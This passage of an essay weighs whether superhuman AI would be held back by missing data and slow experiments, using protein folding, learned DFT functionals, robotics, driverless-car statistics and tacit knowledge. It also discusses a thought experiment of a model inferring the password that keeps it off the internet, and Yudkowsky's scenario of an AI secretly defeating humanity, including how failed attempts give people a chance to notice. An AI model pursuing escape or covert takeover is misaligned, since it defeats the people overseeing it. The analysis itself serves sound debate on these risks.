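Optimists often cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes proteins fold into, as a case where this has already happened. To simulate folding atom by atom from quantum mechanics, a computer must advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Many proteins take milliseconds to fold, so the simulation needs around a trillion steps, each requiring a lot of computation. Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard.

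AlphaFold 2 learned to predict a protein's final shape from its amino acid sequence without simulating the folding, and did so far better than earlier methods. It was therefore a mistake to conclude that prediction was hopeless because brute force was. The scenario Kelly mocked, in which an AI solves protein folding within hours of waking up, still looks like a fantasy, but the difficulty of protein folding is a weaker reason to think so than it was in 2008.

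Two features of AlphaFold's case support the sceptics. First, it avoided the heavy computation needed to simulate folding by relying on a great many measurements. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over decades. It also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, which gives clues about which parts touch, so an artificial protein with no relatives offers fewer clues. Second, its task may have been easier than predicting folding in general, because evolution tends to keep proteins that fold reliably.

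Some problems have no such archive. One developer of molecular machines had tried to simulate the chemical reactions that would build diamond parts atom by atom. The methods that were practical to run gave very precise predictions, which then failed in the laboratory. The developer expected AI to help eventually, but only after years of experiments to correct the models. An optimist replied that a superhuman AI might notice regularities in existing data that people had missed, or find a restricted set of designs that obey simpler rules. The developer partly agreed about the designs. When the parts are large, stiff and slow enough, no chemical bonds form or break, so a kind of simulation that needs much less computing works. But making the machine's first parts does involve forming bonds.

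### Teaching a computer the missing term

Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed the trade-off between computation and accuracy more directly. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, they trained a neural network called Skala to supply the unknown term in DFT. Their training data were about 400,000 energy differences, such as that between a molecule and its separate atoms. Most came from methods that treat the wavefunction much more fully than DFT does but are practical only for fairly small systems. Most of the computation needed for accuracy is therefore done in advance, and anyone can then apply the network to larger molecules.

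The current version of Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems. The best conventional functional in the comparison has an error of 3.23, and the widely used B3LYP has an error of 6.38. Both take more computation than Skala. On a graphics processor, Skala takes at most about 30% longer than a good fast functional, while the more accurate conventional type takes three to six times as long as Skala.

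Chemists consider calculations reliable guides to experiments once the error falls to about 1 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. Skala's error is 0.92 kcal/mol for the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, based on 183 of the 200 molecules in the test. The other 17 have electrons that are harder to describe, and this part of the training data contained no molecules of that kind. Including them raises the error to 1.23.

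There is some evidence that Skala has learned physics rather than just memorized answers. Electrons speed up a little as they avoid one another, so a certain part of their energy must always be positive. The designers did not build this rule in. When they trained the network only on the energies needed to pull molecules apart, its predictions broke the rule for most of the atoms they checked, but when they used the full training set, its predictions satisfied it.

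However, Skala learned only what its training data covered. After training on molecules in their resting shapes and on reaction paths, it predicted the shapes of molecules no better than a fairly crude functional. Luise and colleagues then added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, and Skala matched or beat the best conventional functionals at this task. The researchers expect to need much more data for transition metals, such as iron and copper. For molecules whose electrons are very strongly entangled, nobody can yet produce accurate reference data on a large scale.

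Skala is good evidence against the view that greater accuracy always requires more computing, and it needed remarkably few new measurements. But its approach requires a more accurate method to learn from. If that method is also wrong, or takes too much computing to run even on small examples, the data have to come from a laboratory.

### Correcting the answer afterwards

Carvalho and colleagues used laboratory measurements to correct calculated band gaps. They left the physics of PBE, a fast method closely related to LDA, unchanged and trained a network to predict how far its results would be from the measured values. On 132 test materials, the correction cut PBE's average error from 1.13 to 0.41 eV. Some of those materials had been in the training data, and on the rest the corrected error was 0.48 eV. GW's average error was 0.28 eV, but it required at least a thousand times as much computation.

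That is a large gain for almost no computing, but it still falls well short of 1% and may not be enough for some kinds of screening. The best gap for a simple solar cell is between about 1.0 and 1.5 eV. Carvalho and colleagues had 73 materials with measured gaps in that range, and the corrected calculation placed 31 of them within it. A strict filter on that range would have rejected more than half of the right materials. A wider filter would keep more of them, but also more of the wrong ones.

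The quality of the measurements mattered more than their number. The network did worse when Carvalho and colleagues trained it on a larger collection of 3,619 materials, many with less trustworthy measurements. It also remained unreliable for materials with very wide band gaps, such as magnesium oxide, where PBE's errors are largest.

In *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training first on plentiful calculated gaps would help networks that had few measured gaps to learn from. Networks trained only on calculated gaps made large errors on measured ones, as one would expect, since a perfect imitation of PBE repeats PBE's mistakes. But when networks also trained on a tenth of the 1,534 measured gaps set aside for training, those that had first trained on calculated gaps did much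 better than those that had not. The advantage shrank as the researchers supplied more measurements.

The preparation could also do harm. Wang and colleagues left out one family of materials at a time and tested the networks on the missing family. Silicides and antimonides, compounds of silicon and antimony, were generally the hardest, and preparation with calculated gaps did the most harm on these two families. PBE's errors are also largest for them. Both families are small, so chance may explain part of the result, but it is consistent with the networks having learned the simulator's mistakes. This problem would affect people looking for new kinds of material, for which existing data help least.

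### Robots that practise in a simulator

A simulated robot can practise far faster than a real one and breaks nothing when it falls. But simulators are imprecise about friction, soft materials, worn joints and small delays between a command and a movement. A robot that trains long enough in simulation will exploit these inaccuracies and learn movements that fail on real hardware.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. Engineers randomly vary the simulated weights, friction, delays and lighting, so that the robot cannot rely on any one setting and real conditions may fall within the range it has trained on. They can also measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match, or finish the training on the real machine.

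In a 2018 OpenAI experiment, a robot hand trained in a randomised simulation learned to turn a block in its fingers to one requested position after another. Its median was 50 successful turns in a row in simulation, where the trial stopped at 50, and 13 on the real hand. Without randomisation in training, the median on the real hand was zero. Randomisation made the difference between a useless robot and a fairly capable one, but a high score in the simulator still greatly overstated how well the real hand would work. These results are too old to indicate how large the gap is today.

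Engineers can vary only the conditions they think of, although random pushes can stand in for some of those they forget. They can also take Gwern's advice and change the problem. A factory with good lighting, marked floors and identical parts is much more like a simulator than a family kitchen is. Robots trained in simulation should therefore be useful in factories well before homes, even with equally good software.

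### Cells without a simulator

Cell biology lacks even a good simulator for training AI. Biologists know the physics of atoms, but they do not know all the reactions in a cell or how fast each one runs. So models built to predict how a cell responds to a change in its genes are trained mainly on experimental data. A laboratory switches a gene on or off and measures the activity of thousands of others. If a model could predict the outcome for genes or pairs of genes that nobody had tried, it would replace many experiments and speed up the search for drugs.

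In a 2025 paper in Nature Methods, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. Five of the models were foundation models, which had first been trained on large collections of data from individual cells. One of the rules predicts the effect of changing a pair of genes by adding the effects of changing each gene alone. If changing one raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and changing the other lowers it by half a unit, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5 units. None of the seven models did better than the simple rules.

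Adding the effects ignores any interaction between the two genes, which is what one would most want a model to predict. The result therefore reflects poorly on the models of that date, though how poorly depends partly on the scoring. Most genes barely respond to most changes, so a rule that predicts little or no response can earn a good average score while missing the few responses that matter to a drug developer.

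It is also hard to tell whether the models were too weak or had too little data. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make roughly 200 million pairs, and two genes may interact in one type of cell but not in another. Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of these combinations. If interactions follow a small number of general rules, a better model might find those rules in the existing data, but if each interaction depends on its own biochemical details, even a superhuman model would need results from new experiments.

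## Data that nobody has collected

For many subjects, including gene interactions, no archive yet contains the answers. An AI that has read everything might still infer more from it than people have, or find cheaper ways to collect the missing data. The better it can do either, the less the shortage matters.

### Theories that fit the same data

*Underdetermination* means that the available data fit several hypotheses equally well. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

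Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, shows why more intelligence may not help. For two theories A and B and some data D,

odds of A over B after seeing D = odds before × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

P(D | A) is the probability of getting those data if A is true. If both theories predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A physicist can still prefer the simpler theory, but its simplicity was already a reason to prefer it before the accelerator ran.

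Existing data rarely leave the choice between theories completely open, however. Suppose theory A predicts a new particle with a mass of 20 TeV (trillion electronvolts) and theory B predicts one of 50 TeV. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, collides protons with a total energy of 13.6 TeV, so it can produce neither. But in many theories, a particle too heavy to produce still slightly shifts the rate of ordinary collisions. The fractional shift is roughly the square of the ratio of the collision energy to the particle's mass. At a collision energy of 2 TeV, that is 1% for A and 0.16% for B, so someone who could calculate and measure the rate to within 0.1% could tell the theories apart. A superhuman AI might do the calculation, but the measurement would still take at least a million collisions of the right kind, because the relative random error shrinks only with the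 square root of the number of collisions.

Sometimes an AI misses the answer even when the data are sufficient to find it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* describes an experiment in which researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned the underlying law. The model predicted orbits well, but the force law that the researchers recovered from it made no physical sense. Newton had found the right law from the same kind of data. Sceptics therefore cannot blame a shortage of data for this failure of reasoning, which a better AI could correct.

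### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a theorem about what analysis can add. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Write H(X) for someone's uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) for the uncertainty that remains, on average, after they learn Y. The information that Y holds about X is the difference:

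I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The *data-processing inequality* says that if Z is computed from Y alone, Z holds no more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

For example, suppose a drug is initially as likely to work as not, and a trial gives the right answer 90% of the time. The trial result holds 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works. An AI can write a thousand pages of analysis from that one result, but the pages will still hold at most 0.53 bits on that question. A second, independent trial of the same quality raises the total to 0.74 bits.

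A popular remedy for the shortage of data is to have AI models write training material for other models. Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, told a reader that in most fields such material can only summarise what was already in the training data. He granted that it might help models learn from the data they already had, which they did badly at the time. Both points are consistent with the theorem, because a model can fail to use information it already has.

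Sceptics can conclude only so much from the inequality, mainly because it caps the information in the data without showing how much of it people have managed to extract. An encrypted letter may contain every word of the original, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from it. In mathematics, the axioms already determine which theorems follow from them, yet finding the proofs is very valuable. The inequality also takes the data, Y, as given, whereas an AI that can order another trial has more than Y to work with.

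### Guessing a password

The computational physicist who proposed the band-gap test also devised an example to distinguish a lack of information from a lack of computing power. An employee of an AI company spends a week chatting with a new model. The same employee set the password that keeps the model off the internet, which is at most ten characters long. Given a month of computing, could the model work out the password from the chat log alone and get it right on the first guess?

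The physicist put the number of possible passwords at roughly 10¹⁴, which fits a password of ten lower-case letters (26¹⁰ is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴). Allowing capitals and digits raises the number to 62¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁷. But people do not choose passwords at random, so the model can start from leaked password lists and then use the log. An employee who writes like a native English speaker is more likely to have chosen an English word than a Polish one, and the model can probably infer the employee's rough age and education from the log too. Suppose this leaves a million equally likely passwords. The model has cut the possibilities by a factor of more than 800 billion, but its one guess still has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

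To do better, the model would have to work out how likely the employee was to type each reply for each possible password, which requires a model of the employee's brain. The physicist imagined a drastically simplified brain of 100 billion neurons, each either on or off, that differs from a known template in at most 1% of them. Even if that 1% is identified, there are 2 to the power of a billion possible brains. The model would also need data on what else affected the replies, such as a shouting boss or a car alarm in the night.

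Then the physicist made the puzzle simpler. The model finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. This makes guessing much easier, because there are far fewer cat names than passwords, but the chat log is now almost useless. The employee's parents adopted the cat from somebody else, so its name depends on the tastes of a stranger who met the parents once, twenty years ago. The log contains almost no information about the name, and by the data-processing inequality, neither does anything computed from it. The model can therefore do no better than guess the most popular name. If one cat in a hundred has that name, the model has a one in a hundred chance of being right, the same as anyone else with the list of names.

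The example depends heavily on its rules, which allow one guess and no questions. A model that was still chatting could bring up pets, and one with a thousand guesses could try a thousand names. The limit on attempts and the employee's silence about the cat therefore protect the password more than any weakness in the model's reasoning does.

### The alien message

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, from May 2008, is the best-known case for the opposite view. On a world where the average IQ is 140, stars all over the sky start to brighten and dim, one each second. Observers read the changes as bits and record 4,194,304 of them in a month and a half. Physicists and cryptographers study the pattern for the next ten years and come to suspect that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives, then a third ten years later, and by then they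 have worked out much of the physics of the place the pictures come from.

The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim aliens who are running humanity's universe as a simulation. People study them for a very long time, talk their way onto the aliens' network and order proteins that assemble into tiny machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, but for the aliens only three days have passed since the conversation began. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens for its programmers.

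Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly and watched a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would take Einstein's seriously.

Yudkowsky's argument is about how much data can rule out. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. This limit is very high. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits for the colour of each pixel, has about 7.4 million bits. Some defenders of the claim guess that a computer program for the laws of physics would fit into a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. If so, a single frame could carry about 900 times as many bits as it takes to pick out the right program. Yudkowsky complained that people hear that there is a limit and assume it is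 near what humans can do.

Better reasoning reduces the number of observations needed, but it doesn't eliminate the need for them. If each observation lets a perfect reasoner discard half of the remaining hypotheses, even a perfect reasoner needs 30 observations to find the right one among a billion. A weaker reasoner that discards a quarter each time needs 72.

### Three frames of an apple

The physicist with the password example, who writes as titotal, replied to Yudkowsky that an observer can learn a lot from the first few frames. By comparing them, an AI could work out that there are objects, that they move in three dimensions, and that the apple is accelerating. The amount it learns from each new frame then falls quickly, because frame 21 looks almost exactly as anyone would predict from the first 20. The number of raw bits is a poor measure of how much an observer can learn from a camera,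 since a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains many bits but almost no information about the scene.

More seriously, the apple is falling in a way that fits many theories. Newton's law says that all masses attract one another. A video of two falling apples shows both of them accelerating downwards together and neither moving towards the other, which looks like evidence against it. Take two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. Newton's formula gives a force between them of

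F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds this force would move each apple just over a nanometre, or about a dozen atoms' width. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because of an error that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Averaging over many videos would not necessarily remove the effect of the air, because two apples close together change the flow of air around them, which could push them together as gravity would.

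An AI that knew nothing about the Earth could explain the apple's fall more simply than Newton's law does. Perhaps the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies out of view. To measure the attraction between two objects in the laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's was even subtler. It included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found only after many years of precise observation.

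titotal had also played a trick on readers. Both of the pictures in the post, an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics made without any law of gravity, so nobody could have deduced one from them.

Yudkowsky's defenders suggested using other details in the video, such as how light bends at the edges of the lens or scatters in the apple's skin, and working towards relativity from there. titotal replied that each of these depends on further unknowns, such as temperature. The defenders have a better reply, because titotal's own list of rival theories includes an accelerating spaceship. Einstein began his work on general relativity with the idea that someone in such a spaceship could not tell the acceleration from gravity. An AI that considered the spaceship would have taken a first step towards the theory, though it would have no reason yet to prefer it.

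The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky asks whether a perfect reasoner would *think of* the right theory, while titotal asks whether the video would give it good grounds to *believe* the theory. They also assume different amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky's standard is *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical ideal that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. He acknowledges that no computer can carry it out, and bets only that no real mind will ever come close to using its data fully. titotal grants the AI excellent mathematics and the ability to decode the image, but expects it to work with finite computing. Granting the decoding is reasonable, because Science News' *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* describes a method that finds the width of an image from a bare string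 of bits, even when a quarter of them have been flipped.

The story and the reply both assume an AI that starts with no knowledge of physics, but no real AI does. As titotal points out, an AI with internet access can look up general relativity on Wikipedia. For curing diseases, the important question is how much people have overlooked in the data they already have, and neither the story nor the reply estimates this. Even in the story, people learn most of what they need for the final plan from the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments the aliens had done.

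### How many miles without a death

Some facts are hard to learn because the relevant events hardly ever happen. Suppose a driverless car causes deaths at an unknown rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below some level, one needs enough miles that a car at that level would have had a death with at least 95% probability. So e^(−λn) must be 0.05 or less, which gives

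n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Showing that self-driving cars cause no more than 1 death per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles of driving without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND, an American research institute, did this calculation in 2016 with the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. For 50% confidence, 67 million miles would be enough, according to Driverless Future, which counts fatal crashes instead of deaths.

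Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 5 | 1,051 million |

Proving a modest improvement on human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND estimated it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. The paper objects that RAND's calculation relied on a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when crashes are few.

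Driverless cars have now covered about the distance in RAND's simplest case. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including about 50 million in the last three months. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling into the road and being hit by another car, which drove off. Waymo's safety comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault. If this death counts and there were no others, the mileage shows with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 1.75 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the national average for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report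 on fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because they are far more common than deaths. By Waymo's count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58, a gap far too large to be luck. To conclude that the cars also prevent deaths, one has to assume that their serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of other drivers. This is plausible, but the cars have not yet driven enough miles to confirm it.

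A perfect safety record is weak evidence when the sample is small. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a distance over which an average driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes. An average driver would have had a 30% chance of having none. By June Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there and still reported no serious crashes, but an average driver would have had a 15% chance of the same result.

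An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the general finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reported 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, counting only those a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the others have mileage data but, unlike Waymo, have not released it.

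The comparison also leaves out conditions in which driverless cars have driven too few miles. Waymo's figures cover city streets but not motorways, in places with hardly any snow, and the cars use only roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Some critics think the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

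In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety engineer gave the best reply to RAND's arithmetic. Nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, so the test miles should add to earlier evidence. Suppose engineers have good grounds to be 90% sure that a car's death rate is 1 per billion miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 per 100 million. After 100 million miles without a death, about a third of the miles that RAND's arithmetic required, Bayes' rule makes them about 96% sure of the lower rate. But this result depends on whether the initial 90% was justified. The old miles also count fully only if the car and its surroundings stay the same, and developers keep changing the software.

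A superhuman AI engineer could probably design a safer car and give better reasons to trust it before the first drive, but it could not measure the car's death rate without data from actual driving. The same applies to medicine, where ruling out a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000 patients takes about 30,000 patients without a case. Companies can collect such data faster by running more cars or enrolling more patients, so the limits are mainly money and volunteers, except where a harm takes years to appear.

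### Robots short of practice

Language models learned from the internet, but robots have no comparable source of data. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That is about 12 trillion words, read at 230 words a minute without a break. Nobody has recorded anything close to 100,000 years of robots handling objects.

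People can collect such recordings by steering robots by remote control, but each hour of data takes an hour of work. A thousand operators working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400 years to reach Goldberg's figure. A million robots doing useful work for 20 hours a day would collect that much in about six weeks, but few customers will buy robots that do not work yet. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for a few paid jobs, such as sorting parcels, and letting them collect data as they work.

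Others expect to close the gap with videos of people working or with practice in simulation. Video is plentiful, but it does not record how hard a hand grips, and robots have trouble moving from simulators to real hardware.

The figure of 100,000 years is also based on how much data language models used, and robots may need much less. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles an hour, their 271 million miles amount to about 2,000 years of driving, and they were carrying paying passengers long before then. But driving in mapped cities is a narrow task that requires little physical contact with objects. A household robot has to deal with wet glasses, tangled cables and children. Nobody knows how many years of practice that takes, or how much an AI that learns more efficiently could reduce the number.

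### Knowledge that people have not written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek described another kind of missing data in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning. A planner would need to know which machine stands idle today, which ship is about to sail half empty, and what a particular customer would accept instead of the usual product. Millions of people each know a few such facts, which often go out of date before anyone could send them to a central office. A cleverer planner would not know them either. Hayek thought prices solve much of the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

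The philosopher Michael Polanyi added that people cannot always report what they know. A cyclist stays upright by turning the handlebars towards the side on which the bicycle is falling, but most cyclists could not explain this, and learning the rule does not teach anyone to ride. This is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but have not written down. It matters in science too. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

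Lee applied both ideas to superhuman AI. He wrote that important information is scattered across an organisation or an industry, and that workers could not put some of it into words. When a reader asked why an AI could not persuade those people to help, Lee answered that it could, but not much faster than a person could, and that a company would soon tell its staff to stop answering a stranger who kept asking oddly specific questions.

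That answer works better against a secret plot than against an AI that a company uses openly. Staff who use an AI model at work regularly tell it about their customers, faulty machines and deadlines because those details make its help more useful. Many copies of the model can hold such conversations at once and pool the information, which no human manager can do. Hayek's objection is therefore weaker against this arrangement than against a central planning office. It still applies between companies, which have good reasons to keep secrets from one another, and to facts that do not exist until somebody makes a choice. For example, a customer may not know what substitute to accept until the shop has run out of the usual product.

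Data on tacit skill is harder to collect. An AI can watch a technician through a camera and measure the movements, and it may find patterns that the technician can't describe. But somebody has to install the cameras and sensors, and the AI has to practise on real equipment to find out whether it has learned the skill.

### Choosing what to measure

Amodei replies that the AI he has in mind would run experiments and invent instruments as well as analyse data. He says sceptics who make the common complaint that AI can analyse data better, but cannot produce more data or improve their quality, are thinking of a tool for analysing data that somebody else has collected. In his view, biology often has plenty of data but is short of clear data. The large amounts of protein data he once collected did not show which types of cell the proteins came from or where in the cell they had been, and a better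 instrument could have recorded both.

Choosing the right measurement can save a lot of work. Suppose exactly one of a thousand blood samples is infected, and nobody knows which. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A technician could instead mix a little from each of 500 samples and test the mixture, which shows which half contains the infected sample. Repeating this with the remaining samples finds it in 10 tests, provided that the test can still detect the infection when diluted. Each of these tests yields about one bit of information, while a test on a single sample yields about a hundredth of a bit.

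But no strategy can guarantee finding the sample in fewer than 10 yes-or-no tests, because nine results can distinguish only 512 cases. Going from 500 tests to 10 is a fiftyfold improvement, and no AI, however intelligent, could improve on that without a different kind of test.

Theory can also show scientists where to look. Newton's law, applied to light, predicts that the Sun bends starlight passing close to it by about 0.87 arcseconds, while Einstein's theory predicts 1.75. Once Einstein had calculated this, astronomers knew that photographs of the stars around the Sun during an eclipse could help to decide between the theories, and they took them in 1919. Without his calculation, they could have observed the sky for decades without making this comparison. But the test also required good telescopes, which they already had, and an eclipse, which was due.

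Human scientists may fall well short of choosing the best possible experiments, or they may come fairly close in fields where experiments are expensive and planned for years. Researchers can test this directly by giving AI models a problem whose answer the models cannot have read. In June, ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, described such a test, in which models must find hidden rules by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. Comparing the number of experiments a model needs with the number a good human scientist needs and with the theoretical minimum would show how much room for improvement there is. The test would not account for conditions in a real laboratory, where instruments also break and someone has to build new ones.

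## Experiments that take time

Even an AI that always chose the most informative experiment would have to wait for the result. Testing whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes about two to three years, because that is how long laboratory mice live. If the AI needs the result to design a better drug, it cannot start that work until the experiment ends. *Serial time* is waiting time that nobody can shorten by doing more in parallel, because each step depends on the result of the last.

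Slow projects are often short of money and data too, so it is easy to mistake the cause of the delay. One test is to imagine that laboratories, staff and equipment were free and unlimited. A project stalled for lack of money would start moving, and one that lacked data could usually collect it in parallel. For example, ten times as many driverless cars would cover 300 million test miles in a tenth of the time, but the mouse project would still take years.

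### Many tests in few rounds

Suppose a material survives up to some temperature and cracks above it, and an engineer wants to find that temperature among a million furnace settings. Each test takes a week. With one furnace, the engineer can halve the remaining range each time, so twenty tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

With 99 furnaces, the engineer can space 99 samples evenly across the range. The results show which of 100 sections contains the cracking point. Since 100³ is a million, three rounds are enough. In general, finding a threshold among N ordered options with k tests per round takes

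log N / log(k + 1) rounds, rounded up.

| Tests per round | Rounds (weeks) | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

Using 99 furnaces instead of one cuts the search from 20 weeks to three, but adding another 900 saves only one more week. An AI with cheap robots might choose to run 297 tests instead of 20 to get the answer in three weeks, but it could never finish in less than one week, because each test takes that long.

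If a million chemicals are unrelated, testing one gives no information about the others. A clever order of testing therefore does not help, but there is also no reason to wait between tests. A laboratory with enough equipment could test them all in a single round.

But some single rounds are very long. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes five years, plus the time to recruit them, no matter how many patients it has. Adding patients does make it faster to find out whether the drug affects the death rate at all. Suppose 10% of patients die each year and researchers need about 300 deaths for a clear comparison. A trial with 1,000 patients reaches that number in about three and a half years, and one with 10,000 in less than four months. But four months of data cannot show whether the benefit lasts or whether a side effect appears in the third year.

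Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by finding an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts survival. Confirming that it does takes at least one full-length study, but that study may already exist. For example, an AI might find the sign in stored blood from a trial that ended ten years ago.

### Getting it right the first time

Slow experiments would most hinder a plan that has to succeed quickly or in secret. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky sketched how a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat humanity. His scenario depends on the AI using existing knowledge to invent a new kind of molecular machinery and getting it to work almost immediately. He called this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to think of something better. If the AI had to spend years building prototypes that failed, people would have more time to notice.

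In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results. But they list several ways in which thinking can replace experiments or shorten them:

- Old observations may already contain the answer.
- A quicker test may be just as reliable, or many quick, unreliable tests may add up to a reliable one.
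- One complicated experiment can answer many questions, if the experimenter is able to untangle the results.
- An engineer who cannot choose between ten theories can sometimes build a device that works whichever of them is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers first tested it on new data during the 1919 eclipse, but the drift in Mercury's orbit had already given careful physicists good reason to believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for the test at eight years, which is right only if one counts from an early version of 1911 rather than the finished theory of 1915. The early version helps their case, because it predicted only half the true bending of starlight and Einstein corrected the mistake by further thought, before anyone had measured the bending.

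General relativity is a compact theory, though, and decades of precise observations of Mercury were already available. New machinery with thousands of interacting parts can go wrong in many more ways. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers already build space probes that have to work the first time. Programmers release half-working software and fix it later because mistakes in software do little harm. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that people have some success even in fields where failure is lethal, so trial and error cannot be the only way to learn. This is good evidence that people use trial and error partly for convenience. But engineers test the parts of a probe on the ground for years, and some probes still fail.

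The Human Genome Project is their example of clever people working on a bottleneck. Its planners allowed fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The doubters can point out that the project took only 13% less time than planned. The optimists can point to the last two years, because a team that had the final methods from the start would have finished far sooner. The dates do not show how much of the earlier work on those methods was thinking and how much was experimenting.

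The computational physicist who proposed the band-gap test objects that every step of such a plan has to work. The physicist divided Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps and put the chance that at least one of them was impossible to calculate in practice above 99%. That number is a guess, and the physicist claims no expertise in biology, but long chains are fragile even with generous odds. If each of five independent steps has an 80% chance of working, the chance that they all work is

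0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

For a 90% chance overall, each step would have to be about 98% reliable.

Experiments improve these odds. If the AI can attempt each step up to three times, and each attempt has a fresh 80% chance of success, each step has a 99.2% chance of succeeding and the whole plan has a 96% chance. The extra attempts take time, and in a secret plan each one gives people another opportunity to notice something odd. The calculation assumes that failures are bad luck. If the AI has misunderstood the physics, its third attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, unless it learns from the failures what was wrong.

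This is a strong objection to the claim that AI could take over suddenly and secretly using a technology nobody has built, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI could cure diseases, because a drug company doesn't have to hide its failures and can repeat a step as often as it can afford to.

### Does a new technology take thirty years?

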